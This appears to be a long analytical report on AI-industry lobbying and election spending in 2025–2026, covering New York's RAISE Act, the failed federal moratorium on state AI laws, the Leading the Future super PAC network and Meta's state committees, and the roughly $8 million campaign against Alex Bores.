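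New York's RAISE Act was narrowed twice. Alex Bores's original bill required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year. The sponsors dropped this requirement after talks with developers, and the legislature passed the bill without it in June 2025. Since developers disliked the audits and had direct access to the sponsors, it is reasonable to infer that they influenced the change. Dropping the audits did not win the industry's support. Clark, for example, still said that Anthropic found the bill too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Bores rejected that criticism because the bill covered only developers that spent very large sums on training.

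Lobbyists then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Much of the campaign went through the American Innovators Network, a group formed in 2025 that presents itself as a voice for startups. Transformer reported that the network planned to spend "north of six figures" against AI regulation in New York, which could mean a few hundred thousand dollars or several million. Andreessen Horowitz also paid an Albany lobbying firm $50,000 to work on the bill.

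The startup argument applied only weakly to the RAISE Act. Few startups could afford to train a model the act covered, so its direct costs would have fallen on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Startups could still have suffered indirectly if those companies had withheld models or passed on their costs. Andreessen Horowitz, which holds stakes in large developers including OpenAI, also had its own interest in the bill.

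Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several big technology companies had also increased their lobbying on AI in New York since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, a month after the bill passed.

In December Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's text with language from California's SB 53. The final agreement with the legislature removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. In return, the sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and gained a new state office to oversee developers.

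The Revolving Door Project attributes the narrowing to lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others. The changes favoured developers and followed six months of pressure. But Andreessen Horowitz had asked for a veto and didn't get one, and a governor worried about conflicting state rules had reason to copy California without any lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version, which was closest to what the large developers could accept. The developers' influence is therefore more plausible than that of the investors who wanted no law at all.

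### The moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped AI safety bills in every state. The Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI and Google pushed for it, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. INCOMPAS, a trade association that includes some of those companies, publicly supported it, as did the US Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz.

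Anthropic was the main exception among the large developers. Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long because AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. But Anthropic was a minor part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters against the moratorium. Child safety groups and musicians' organisations also opposed it.

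Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, decided the outcome. Tennessee has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and Blackburn had long worked on children's online safety. On 29 June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws in both areas. Critics said the exemptions would protect only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole clause.

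The Senate adopted that amendment early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because its supporters expected to lose once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Many of the 99 still wanted some form of preemption. But the vote does show that the largest technology companies, with the White House's support and record lobbying budgets, could not get a Republican Senate to keep the moratorium over the objections of Republican governors.

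### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, when Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the defence bill, but that failed too. On 11 December Trump pursued the same aim by executive order. The order called for a preemption law that would leave states free to legislate on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI.

Andreessen Horowitz had unusually good access to the people writing the order. *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites current and former aides who said that senior White House officials and Republican congressional staff regularly called the firm first when considering moves on AI. They consulted Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, adds that the firm helped shape the order and that a former White House official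 said McCune could veto any AI proposal.

Those accounts are direct evidence of influence, which is rare in this subject, though most of the people who gave them were anonymous. The claim about a veto comes from one former official and is hard to believe literally. It is also hard to tell how much Andreessen Horowitz persuaded the administration and how much the administration already agreed with it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was a technology investor who already favoured preemption. Issue One counted more than 400 AI-related investments that he and the venture firm Craft Ventures still controlled. The administration might well have issued a similar order without Andreessen Horowitz, but the firm probably affected its details.

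### Research on channels of influence

Lobbying on particular bills is only one way to shape policy, and specialists may not consider it the most important. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve an industry at the public's expense. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

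Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts described influence over academics, for example through research funding, and nine described companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the high status that officials give to people from the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The sample is small, and these counts don't measure how well each channel of influence works. Most of these channels don't appear in lobbying reports.

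One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory on 2,664 substantial public comments about AI, submitted in response to 40 federal proposals and requests for information. The study used language models to extract every source cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

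Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own research. When they did, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities, although the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

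Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That fits what they measured, but a company with McCune's access has little need to cite sources in public comments. The study also covers only what commenters submitted, not what agencies did with it. On that question, Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules in general, some of which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

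## How the pro-AI super PACs were set up and funded

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in pledges. They modelled it on Fairshake, the super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections, and one of Fairshake's strategists helps run Leading the Future. Meta separately funded its own committees in state elections.

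### The Fairshake model

Fairshake had two affiliated super PACs, Defend American Jobs, which supported Republican candidates, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. Fortune (2024) reported that the network had more than $85 million to spend by the start of February 2024, nine months before the election. Members of Congress could see the total in FEC filings, so the money could influence them before Fairshake spent it.

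The Fairshake network supported allies and attacked opponents in both parties. A person familiar with the strategy told the New Yorker, as quoted in Transformer, that Fairshake would help pro-crypto politicians but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024*, a tracker that uses FEC data, counted more than $133 million in spending by crypto committees, more than half of it on five races.

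| Candidate | Race | Crypto committees' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (Republican) | Ohio, Senate | $40.1 million in support | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (Democrat) | Michigan, Senate | $10.0 million in support | Won |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Arizona, Senate | $10.0 million in support | Won |
| Katie Porter (Democrat) | California, Senate primary | $10.0 million against | Lost |
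| Dan Helmer (Democrat) | Virginia, House primary | $4.0 million in support | Lost |

Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. None of its advertisements for Moreno did, according to The Washington Times (2024), and one promised that he would support Donald Trump's economic agenda and deal with the border. Transformer describes another that called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. Few people vote on crypto policy, so an advertisement about the border or a candidate's character is likely to sway more voters, and politicians still know who paid for it.

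Fairshake won almost all of its races, but that record overstates the effect of its spending. White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, counts the West Virginia Senate primary among its successes. Defend American Jobs spent $1.5 million there supporting Jim Justice, the sitting governor, who would probably have won without it. Helmer lost despite $4 million in support. Still, a senator deciding how to vote on a crypto bill couldn't know whether $40 million had decided the Ohio race, and it was safer to assume it had.

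The threat also continued after the 2024 election. Fairshake held $141 million in October 2025, more than it and its affiliates had spent during the 2024 campaign, according to Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), an article for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

### Founders, donors and managers

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and announced its launch on 25 August. The five backers named in the announcement were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Conway owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software.

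Four people gave $75 million, almost all of the money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists their gifts by date. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025, three days before the launch, and the same amount again on 11 February 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Perplexity, one of the founders, gave $100,000.

Andreessen and Horowitz had already funded the crypto super PACs that served as the model for the pro-AI ones. Massoglia reports that they gave $70 million to Fairshake and other crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle. The Brockmans had never made political donations close to this size.

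Two consultants, one from each party, manage the network. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a Republican firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (AlbanyCEO, 2025) reprints a press release in which the firm says it has raised more than $2 billion online for clients since 2009. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist.

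Moffatt and Vlasto planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. According to The Decoder, they said they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation. The network's main demand was a national framework for AI. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called this phrase the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. That description was fair in early 2026, though a national framework could in principle be stricter than any state's law, because Leading the Future had supported overriding state laws without a framework in place and had still not said what its own would contain.

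### The party arms and the nonprofit

Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs rather than buying election advertisements itself. American Mission, which supports Republicans, registered on 20 August 2025, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, registered on 15 October. Their websites give almost the same mission statement, with the party's name changed. Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission.

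The split between Think Big and American Mission lets the same donors send opposite messages to different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". If a single committee had run both advertisements under its own name, voters and opponents could easily have exposed the contradiction.

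Most of the advertisements, like Fairshake's, do not mention the industry that funds them. The one for Gober mentioned only support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune links the omission to polls in which most voters are sceptical of AI and do not want data centres near them. These views give AI companies a stronger reason to avoid the subject than crypto companies had, since most voters had no firm view on crypto.

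American Mission spent a modest sum on Gober in the primary for an open seat, about $747,000 through late February 2026, but its ads made up nearly half of all advertising on the candidate's behalf. Gober won the nomination.

By the election, the network had spent $37.3 million on 50 federal races, according to Citation Needed. Like Fairshake, it supported candidates in both parties, spending $18.8 million to support Republicans and $10.3 million to support Democrats. It spent another $8.2 million against Democrats, essentially all of it against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and nothing against Republicans.

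Leading the Future also spends on state elections. In early 2026, it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

Build American AI is the network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story, reported that on 24 November the group announced a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national policy that would override state laws. The campaign coincided with the attempt to add preemption of state laws to the defence bill.

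Build American AI also presents itself as a popular movement, and claimed more than 500,000 grassroots supporters by early 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking for people's contact details, or about a dollar per name. Some of the advertisements said that Congress must act now, which readers could easily have mistaken for a call for stricter rules. Most of the people on the list are real, as far as Transformer could tell, but signing up shows little commitment.

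Crypto companies had used the same method. Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major donor to Fairshake, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which graded politicians on their crypto positions and organised supporters to contact Congress. According to Transformer, the group made it harder for politicians to treat crypto policy as the concern of a few executives.

Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and began a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group also announced a third super PAC for advertising, Building the Future, to back candidates who support data centres. The super PAC began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million.

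### Pledges, announcements and filings

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $50 million to $140 million because they count different things.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at the launch | More than $100 million | Pledges |
| 30 January 2026, announcement | $125 million | The whole network, including nonprofits and probably unpaid pledges |
| 30 January 2026, FEC filing | $50.3 million | Money the main super PAC received in 2025 |
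| 31 March 2026, end of the quarter | $75.5 million | Money the main super PAC had received since it began |
| April 2026, announcement | More than $140 million | The whole network |

Massoglia reports that the first $100 million came from two pledges, $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans. The $125 million announced in January includes that sum, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI, a16z cash flows to AI super PAC*, which has a copy of an Axios story. The network had therefore added about $25 million since August.

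On the same day, the main super PAC reported receipts of $50.3 million for 2025. Gifts from Conway and Lonsdale to the party arms bring the total to about $51 million, which is $74 million less than the announced $125 million. Half of each founding pledge was still unpaid at the end of 2025, which accounts for $50 million of the gap. The remaining $24 million probably went to Build American AI.

The network's cash supports this estimate. The network said it had $70 million in hand at the start of 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $49.6 million in federal filings. Cash in hand excludes pledges, so the other $20 million must have been in accounts that do not report to the FEC, most likely the nonprofit's. If Build American AI had raised about $24 million and still held $20 million, it had spent about $4 million,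 which is plausible five weeks into a $10 million campaign. No public filing confirms the nonprofit's amounts.

Transformer found in FEC data that the super PAC gave Build American AI $500,000 in 2025. NOTUS's account could be read as putting the figure at $5 million, but the smaller figure must be right. The super PAC raised $50.3 million and ended the year with $39.3 million, so it spent $11 million. Of that, $5 million went to each of its two party arms, which left $1 million for everything else.

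Andreessen and Horowitz paid the second half of their pledge in February, which took the main super PAC's total to $75.5 million by the end of March. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the super PAC had spent $24.4 million by then, almost all of it on transfers to other committees in the network. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network now claimed $140 million. The $15 million increase since January probably went mostly to the nonprofit, because the February gifts had already been pledged.

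The super PACs received hardly any large gifts after that. The main committee transferred another $10 million to each party arm in the second quarter and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's total for the network after the election is $80.8 million, but the gifts it lists by name add up to about $75.9 million, apparently because it counted a $5 million transfer to Think Big as new money. It lists only $25 million from the Brockmans, half of what they had pledged.

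In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) says that a few technology investors had put more than $125 million into the network by the end of April. That total appears to count the same $50 million twice, because it includes $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and then $50 million from their firm. Removing the duplicate leaves about $75 million. The network also announced a figure of $125 million, but the match is a coincidence.

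### Payments through Delaware companies

The complaint, filed on 5 May 2026, concerns payments by the party arms, Think Big and American Mission, to two companies. Think Big had spent $6.7 million and reported paying 96.8 percent of it to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4.4 million and reported paying about 94 percent of it to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network.

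The two companies supposedly provided almost everything a campaign needs. American Mission paid Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Think Big's payments to Lantern also covered polling, research and direct mail. A new firm rarely does all of this itself, so the companies probably passed most of the money to other suppliers, whose names do not appear in the filings.

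This arrangement hides the suppliers but not the donors. Hiding the suppliers matters because outsiders check for illegal coordination partly by looking for suppliers that work for both a super PAC and a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that campaign firms may also want secrecy so the public doesn't learn that they work against AI regulation.

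Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list what its media firm paid to subcontractors. The commission's reasons were that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract with the campaign at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions.

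Some earlier cases support that argument. A Louisiana Senate campaign used its media firm to pay a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke, so that the company's name would not appear in the campaign's reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through a consultant. The FEC treated both as violations. But investigators in those cases had established who received the money and why. The evidence against Lantern and Summit Ridge is circumstantial, and the complaint itself states that public records do not show whether they have their own officers or staff.

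The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee. They held that a committee must name the final supplier only if the intermediary company is a conduit. The Campaign Legal Center is challenging that dismissal in court. The complaint against the AI super PACs contains enough evidence to justify an investigation, but the FEC could not open one without a quorum.

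By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The dispute over OpenAI's role

OpenAI says it neither funds nor controls Leading the Future. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, says that the company has never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations". Some OpenAI employees had asked for a public statement. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify the relationship, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

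Lehane connects OpenAI to both networks. He previously ran much of Coinbase's political work, and Transformer says people often credit him with designing the crypto industry's strategy. In 2025 he advised on the creation of Leading the Future, its party arms and Build American AI. OpenAI confirms that he was consulted at the start and says he is not currently involved. People who work in AI policy also believe that Lehane chose Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but that is weak evidence that it is true.

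Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, has challenged OpenAI's account most directly. On 3 May 2026 he wrote to Transformer that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future and fund the nonprofit.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for the network, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that only Moffatt and Vlasto made its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

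FEC filings support OpenAI's denial for the super PACs, because they list gifts from the Brockmans but none from the company. Outsiders cannot check the denial for Build American AI, whose donors are secret. Some of the Brockmans' money may have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future, which raised half of its 2025 funds from them and gave the nonprofit $500,000. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would explain the remark about funding, but the remark about funders having a say would still contradict Hunt, whether the funder was the company or its president.

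Changes in the network's positions are harder to interpret. In spring 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger safety bill, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against Bores. A lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both bills, so the network had moved away from the known position of its largest donors. It may have been following OpenAI, or both may have reacted to public hostility towards AI.

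OpenAI's June statement also said that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing, meaning fake grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X that a watchdog group and a journalist had exposed. Lehane had already told reporters that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of Leading the Future.

### Meta's committees for state elections

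Meta concentrated on state elections and used company money. Its political engagement page lists four committees that support state candidates. In 2025 the company announced the first two, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and, for the rest of the country, the American Technology Excellence Project. It put $20 million into the California committee and $45 million into the national one that year.

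Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run the national committee. Quartz reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republicans. Meta's vice-president for public policy, Brian Rice, said the committee was a response to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Thirty-eight states had already adopted AI laws in 2025 when the committee launched.

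Meta then added one committee to support Republicans, Forge the Future Project, and one to support Democrats, Making Our Tomorrow, as Leading the Future had done. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, citing a New York Times report, puts the total for all four committees at $65 million. Meta's two payments from 2025 add up to the same amount, so the party committees seem to be spending money that Meta had already committed.

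The spending began in Texas and Illinois before the March 2026 primaries. In Texas, where Meta is building three AI data centres, a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Republicans in state races, including those for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The legislature was due to consider data centres and their water use in 2027. In Illinois the money went into at least four legislative races.

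These sums are small for Meta, and $1.2 million is less than 2 percent of the $65 million. But state legislative campaigns are cheap, so the same amount can matter much more there than in a race for Congress. Totals based on FEC data omit this spending because the FEC covers only federal elections.

Meta says that it makes no campaign contribution expecting something in return, and that it supports candidates whose policy positions fit its business interests. Both statements can be true if Meta mainly helps people who already agree with it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy of AI super PACs in general "is to elect kindred spirits."

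### Gifts to Trump's inauguration and super PAC

AI companies and executives also gave money to committees that support President Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia gave $1 million each and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to Massoglia. These gifts came to $5.75 million, a little over 2 percent of the record $245 million the fund raised. A company that gave $1 million was therefore one of many large donors, and the gift alone is unlikely to have bought much influence.

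Larger sums went to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC. Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman co-founded, gave it $5 million a week before the inauguration, the only federal political contribution the company has disclosed. Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. later in 2025. *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, a CNN story on News Channel Nebraska, quotes Brockman as saying the gifts reflected "support for policies that advance American innovation". He also praised the administration's willingness to engage with the AI community.

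Altman gave much less to members of Congress, and the recipients did not all support the moratorium. In October 2024 he gave the legal maximum of $3,300 each to Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. Cruz later wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium, which Blackburn brought down. In 2025 he also gave the maximum to Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it.

NBC News reported in October 2025 that Trump's staff were irritated by the super PAC network Leading the Future, which planned to support candidates from both parties. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, backed a separate nonprofit called Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

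MAGA Inc. has since raised more than $400 million from all its donors. In 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that Trump directs the super PAC's spending, which federal law forbids officeholders from doing. As evidence, the complaint cites Trump's repeated claims that he controls the money.

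## The campaign against Alex Bores and other sponsors of safety bills

Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. He narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act. The network spent almost nothing against any other federal candidate. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, won a seat in Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a primary for the state Senate a few months after the White House helped stop his AI bill.

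### The first target

Bores worked at the data analysis company Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019. By the end he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government, according to City & State (2026), a magazine about New York politics. Scola (2026) reports in the Politico article *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that he earned a master's degree in computer science, worked at several startups and won a seat in the state Assembly in 2022, after a primary decided by fewer than 500 votes.

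In September 2025, three months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Representative Jerry Nadler announced that he would retire. Bores entered the race to succeed him in New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice decide who won the seat.

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding what to do with the act. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story, quotes the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, calling the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. They wanted one national framework instead. They also promised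 to "aggressively oppose" candidates across the country who played "political games" with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Bores replied that he had a computer science degree, two patents and nearly a decade in the technology industry. He said that if the network's backers were scared of being regulated by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". He asked for donations the same morning. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the RAISE Act, called the attack "a badge of honor".

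Donors linked to AI safety groups gave Bores about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and employees of the major AI developers gave another $364,000. The quarter began six weeks before the announcement, so the attack did not prompt all of these gifts.

Three weeks after the announcement, the network raised its pledge from "millions" to at least $10 million, according to Bores's article *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the network actually spent $8.2 million against him. Bores also writes that the founders publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. The published quotations from the November statement do not include that phrase, but a promise to oppose similar candidates everywhere comes close.

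### The advertisements

Before the advertisements appeared, Bores predicted that the network would avoid his AI bill, the RAISE Act, because polls showed broad support for safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Scola. But in December Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, released the first advertisement, which attacked the bill as a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe.

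The same advertisement tried to connect Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, whom it showed in an orange jumpsuit. The connection was thin and ran through effective altruism, a movement that uses data to direct charitable giving and includes many people who worry about AI. Bankman-Fried had been a major funder of the movement, and some of its supporters had attended a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores co-hosted. Bankman-Fried was already in prison when Bores introduced the bill. Vlasto said the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" network.

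Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the RAISE Act advertisement, a sum that buys little television time in New York. Hochul was negotiating over the bill at the time, so the group may have been trying to reach her and other politicians as well as voters.

In late January 2026, Think Big began criticizing Bores over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. It spent $326,000 on an advertisement claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". ICE raids were leading the news, and federal agents in Minneapolis had recently killed two people. Vlasto told Scola that the subject would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the network would run whatever campaign was most effective.

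Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "false and defamatory statements", and similar letters to the television stations. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) describes the dispute. Bores said he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. His campaign said a database patent with his name on it was for reading banks' loan records. Bores also said he left Palantir because of its work for ICE, although City & State notes that the controversy began well before he left.

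That delay is a fair reason to question Bores's account of why he left, but it does not support the advertisement's claim. Vlasto answered the letter by demanding that Bores disclose whether any product he worked on had been used in Palantir's relationship with ICE, although Think Big had already told voters that one had. Vlasto produced no evidence of Bores's involvement.

The attack was also awkward for the network because one of its founding backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big. The two committees are separate in the filings, but Vlasto and Moffatt run both.

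In February, Leading the Future criticised Bores on social media for taking donations from Palantir employees. By June, other groups had spent millions supporting him, and Think Big was calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

Bores's supporters made the attack on him a campaign issue. They told voters in advertisements that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. In another advertisement, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had designed to destroy Bores. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores.

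The network released its Texas advertisement for Chris Gober at the same time as its RAISE Act advertisement. Vlasto told Scola that the pair was meant to show a contrast with Bores's policy. Viewers could hardly have seen that contrast, because the Texas advertisement did not mention AI and Gober had little record on the subject. American Mission paid about $372,000 to air the Texas advertisement, according to The Texas Tribune, more than three times what Think Big spent on the RAISE Act advertisement.

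Gober's advertisement was typical. American Mission's advertisement for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", and also promised support for law enforcement and a lower cost of living. The Texas Tribune found that groups that favour regulation mostly avoided the subject too. The New York race was unusual because both sides told voters about the fight over AI. Even there, the $120,000 spent on the RAISE Act advertisement was less than 2 percent of what the network eventually spent, though Think Big may have aired the advertisement again later.

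Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the two attacks were aimed at other legislators. He thinks the RAISE Act advertisement was meant to show them what would anger the network, and the ICE advertisement what the punishment would be. But a group that only wanted to beat Bores would also have switched from a state AI bill to ICE, because ICE mattered far more to Manhattan Democrats.

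### Spending for and against Bores

Published totals for spending against Bores agree closely, but those for spending in his defence range from $10 million to $19 million. Some totals date from before the primary, when groups were still buying advertisements. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts only Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Politico and Rogelberg, 2026) includes other groups. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), an Associated Press report from the week before the vote, gives both a figure for Public First alone and one that includes other groups.

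| Source and date (2026) | Against Bores | For Bores, all groups | For Bores, Public First only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scola, mid-February | $1.3 million | Not given | Not given |
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | More than $6 million |
| NOTUS, after the primary | About $8 million | Not given | About $13 million |
| Politico, after the primary | $8 million | More than $18 million | About $12 million |
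| Rogelberg, 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | Not given |

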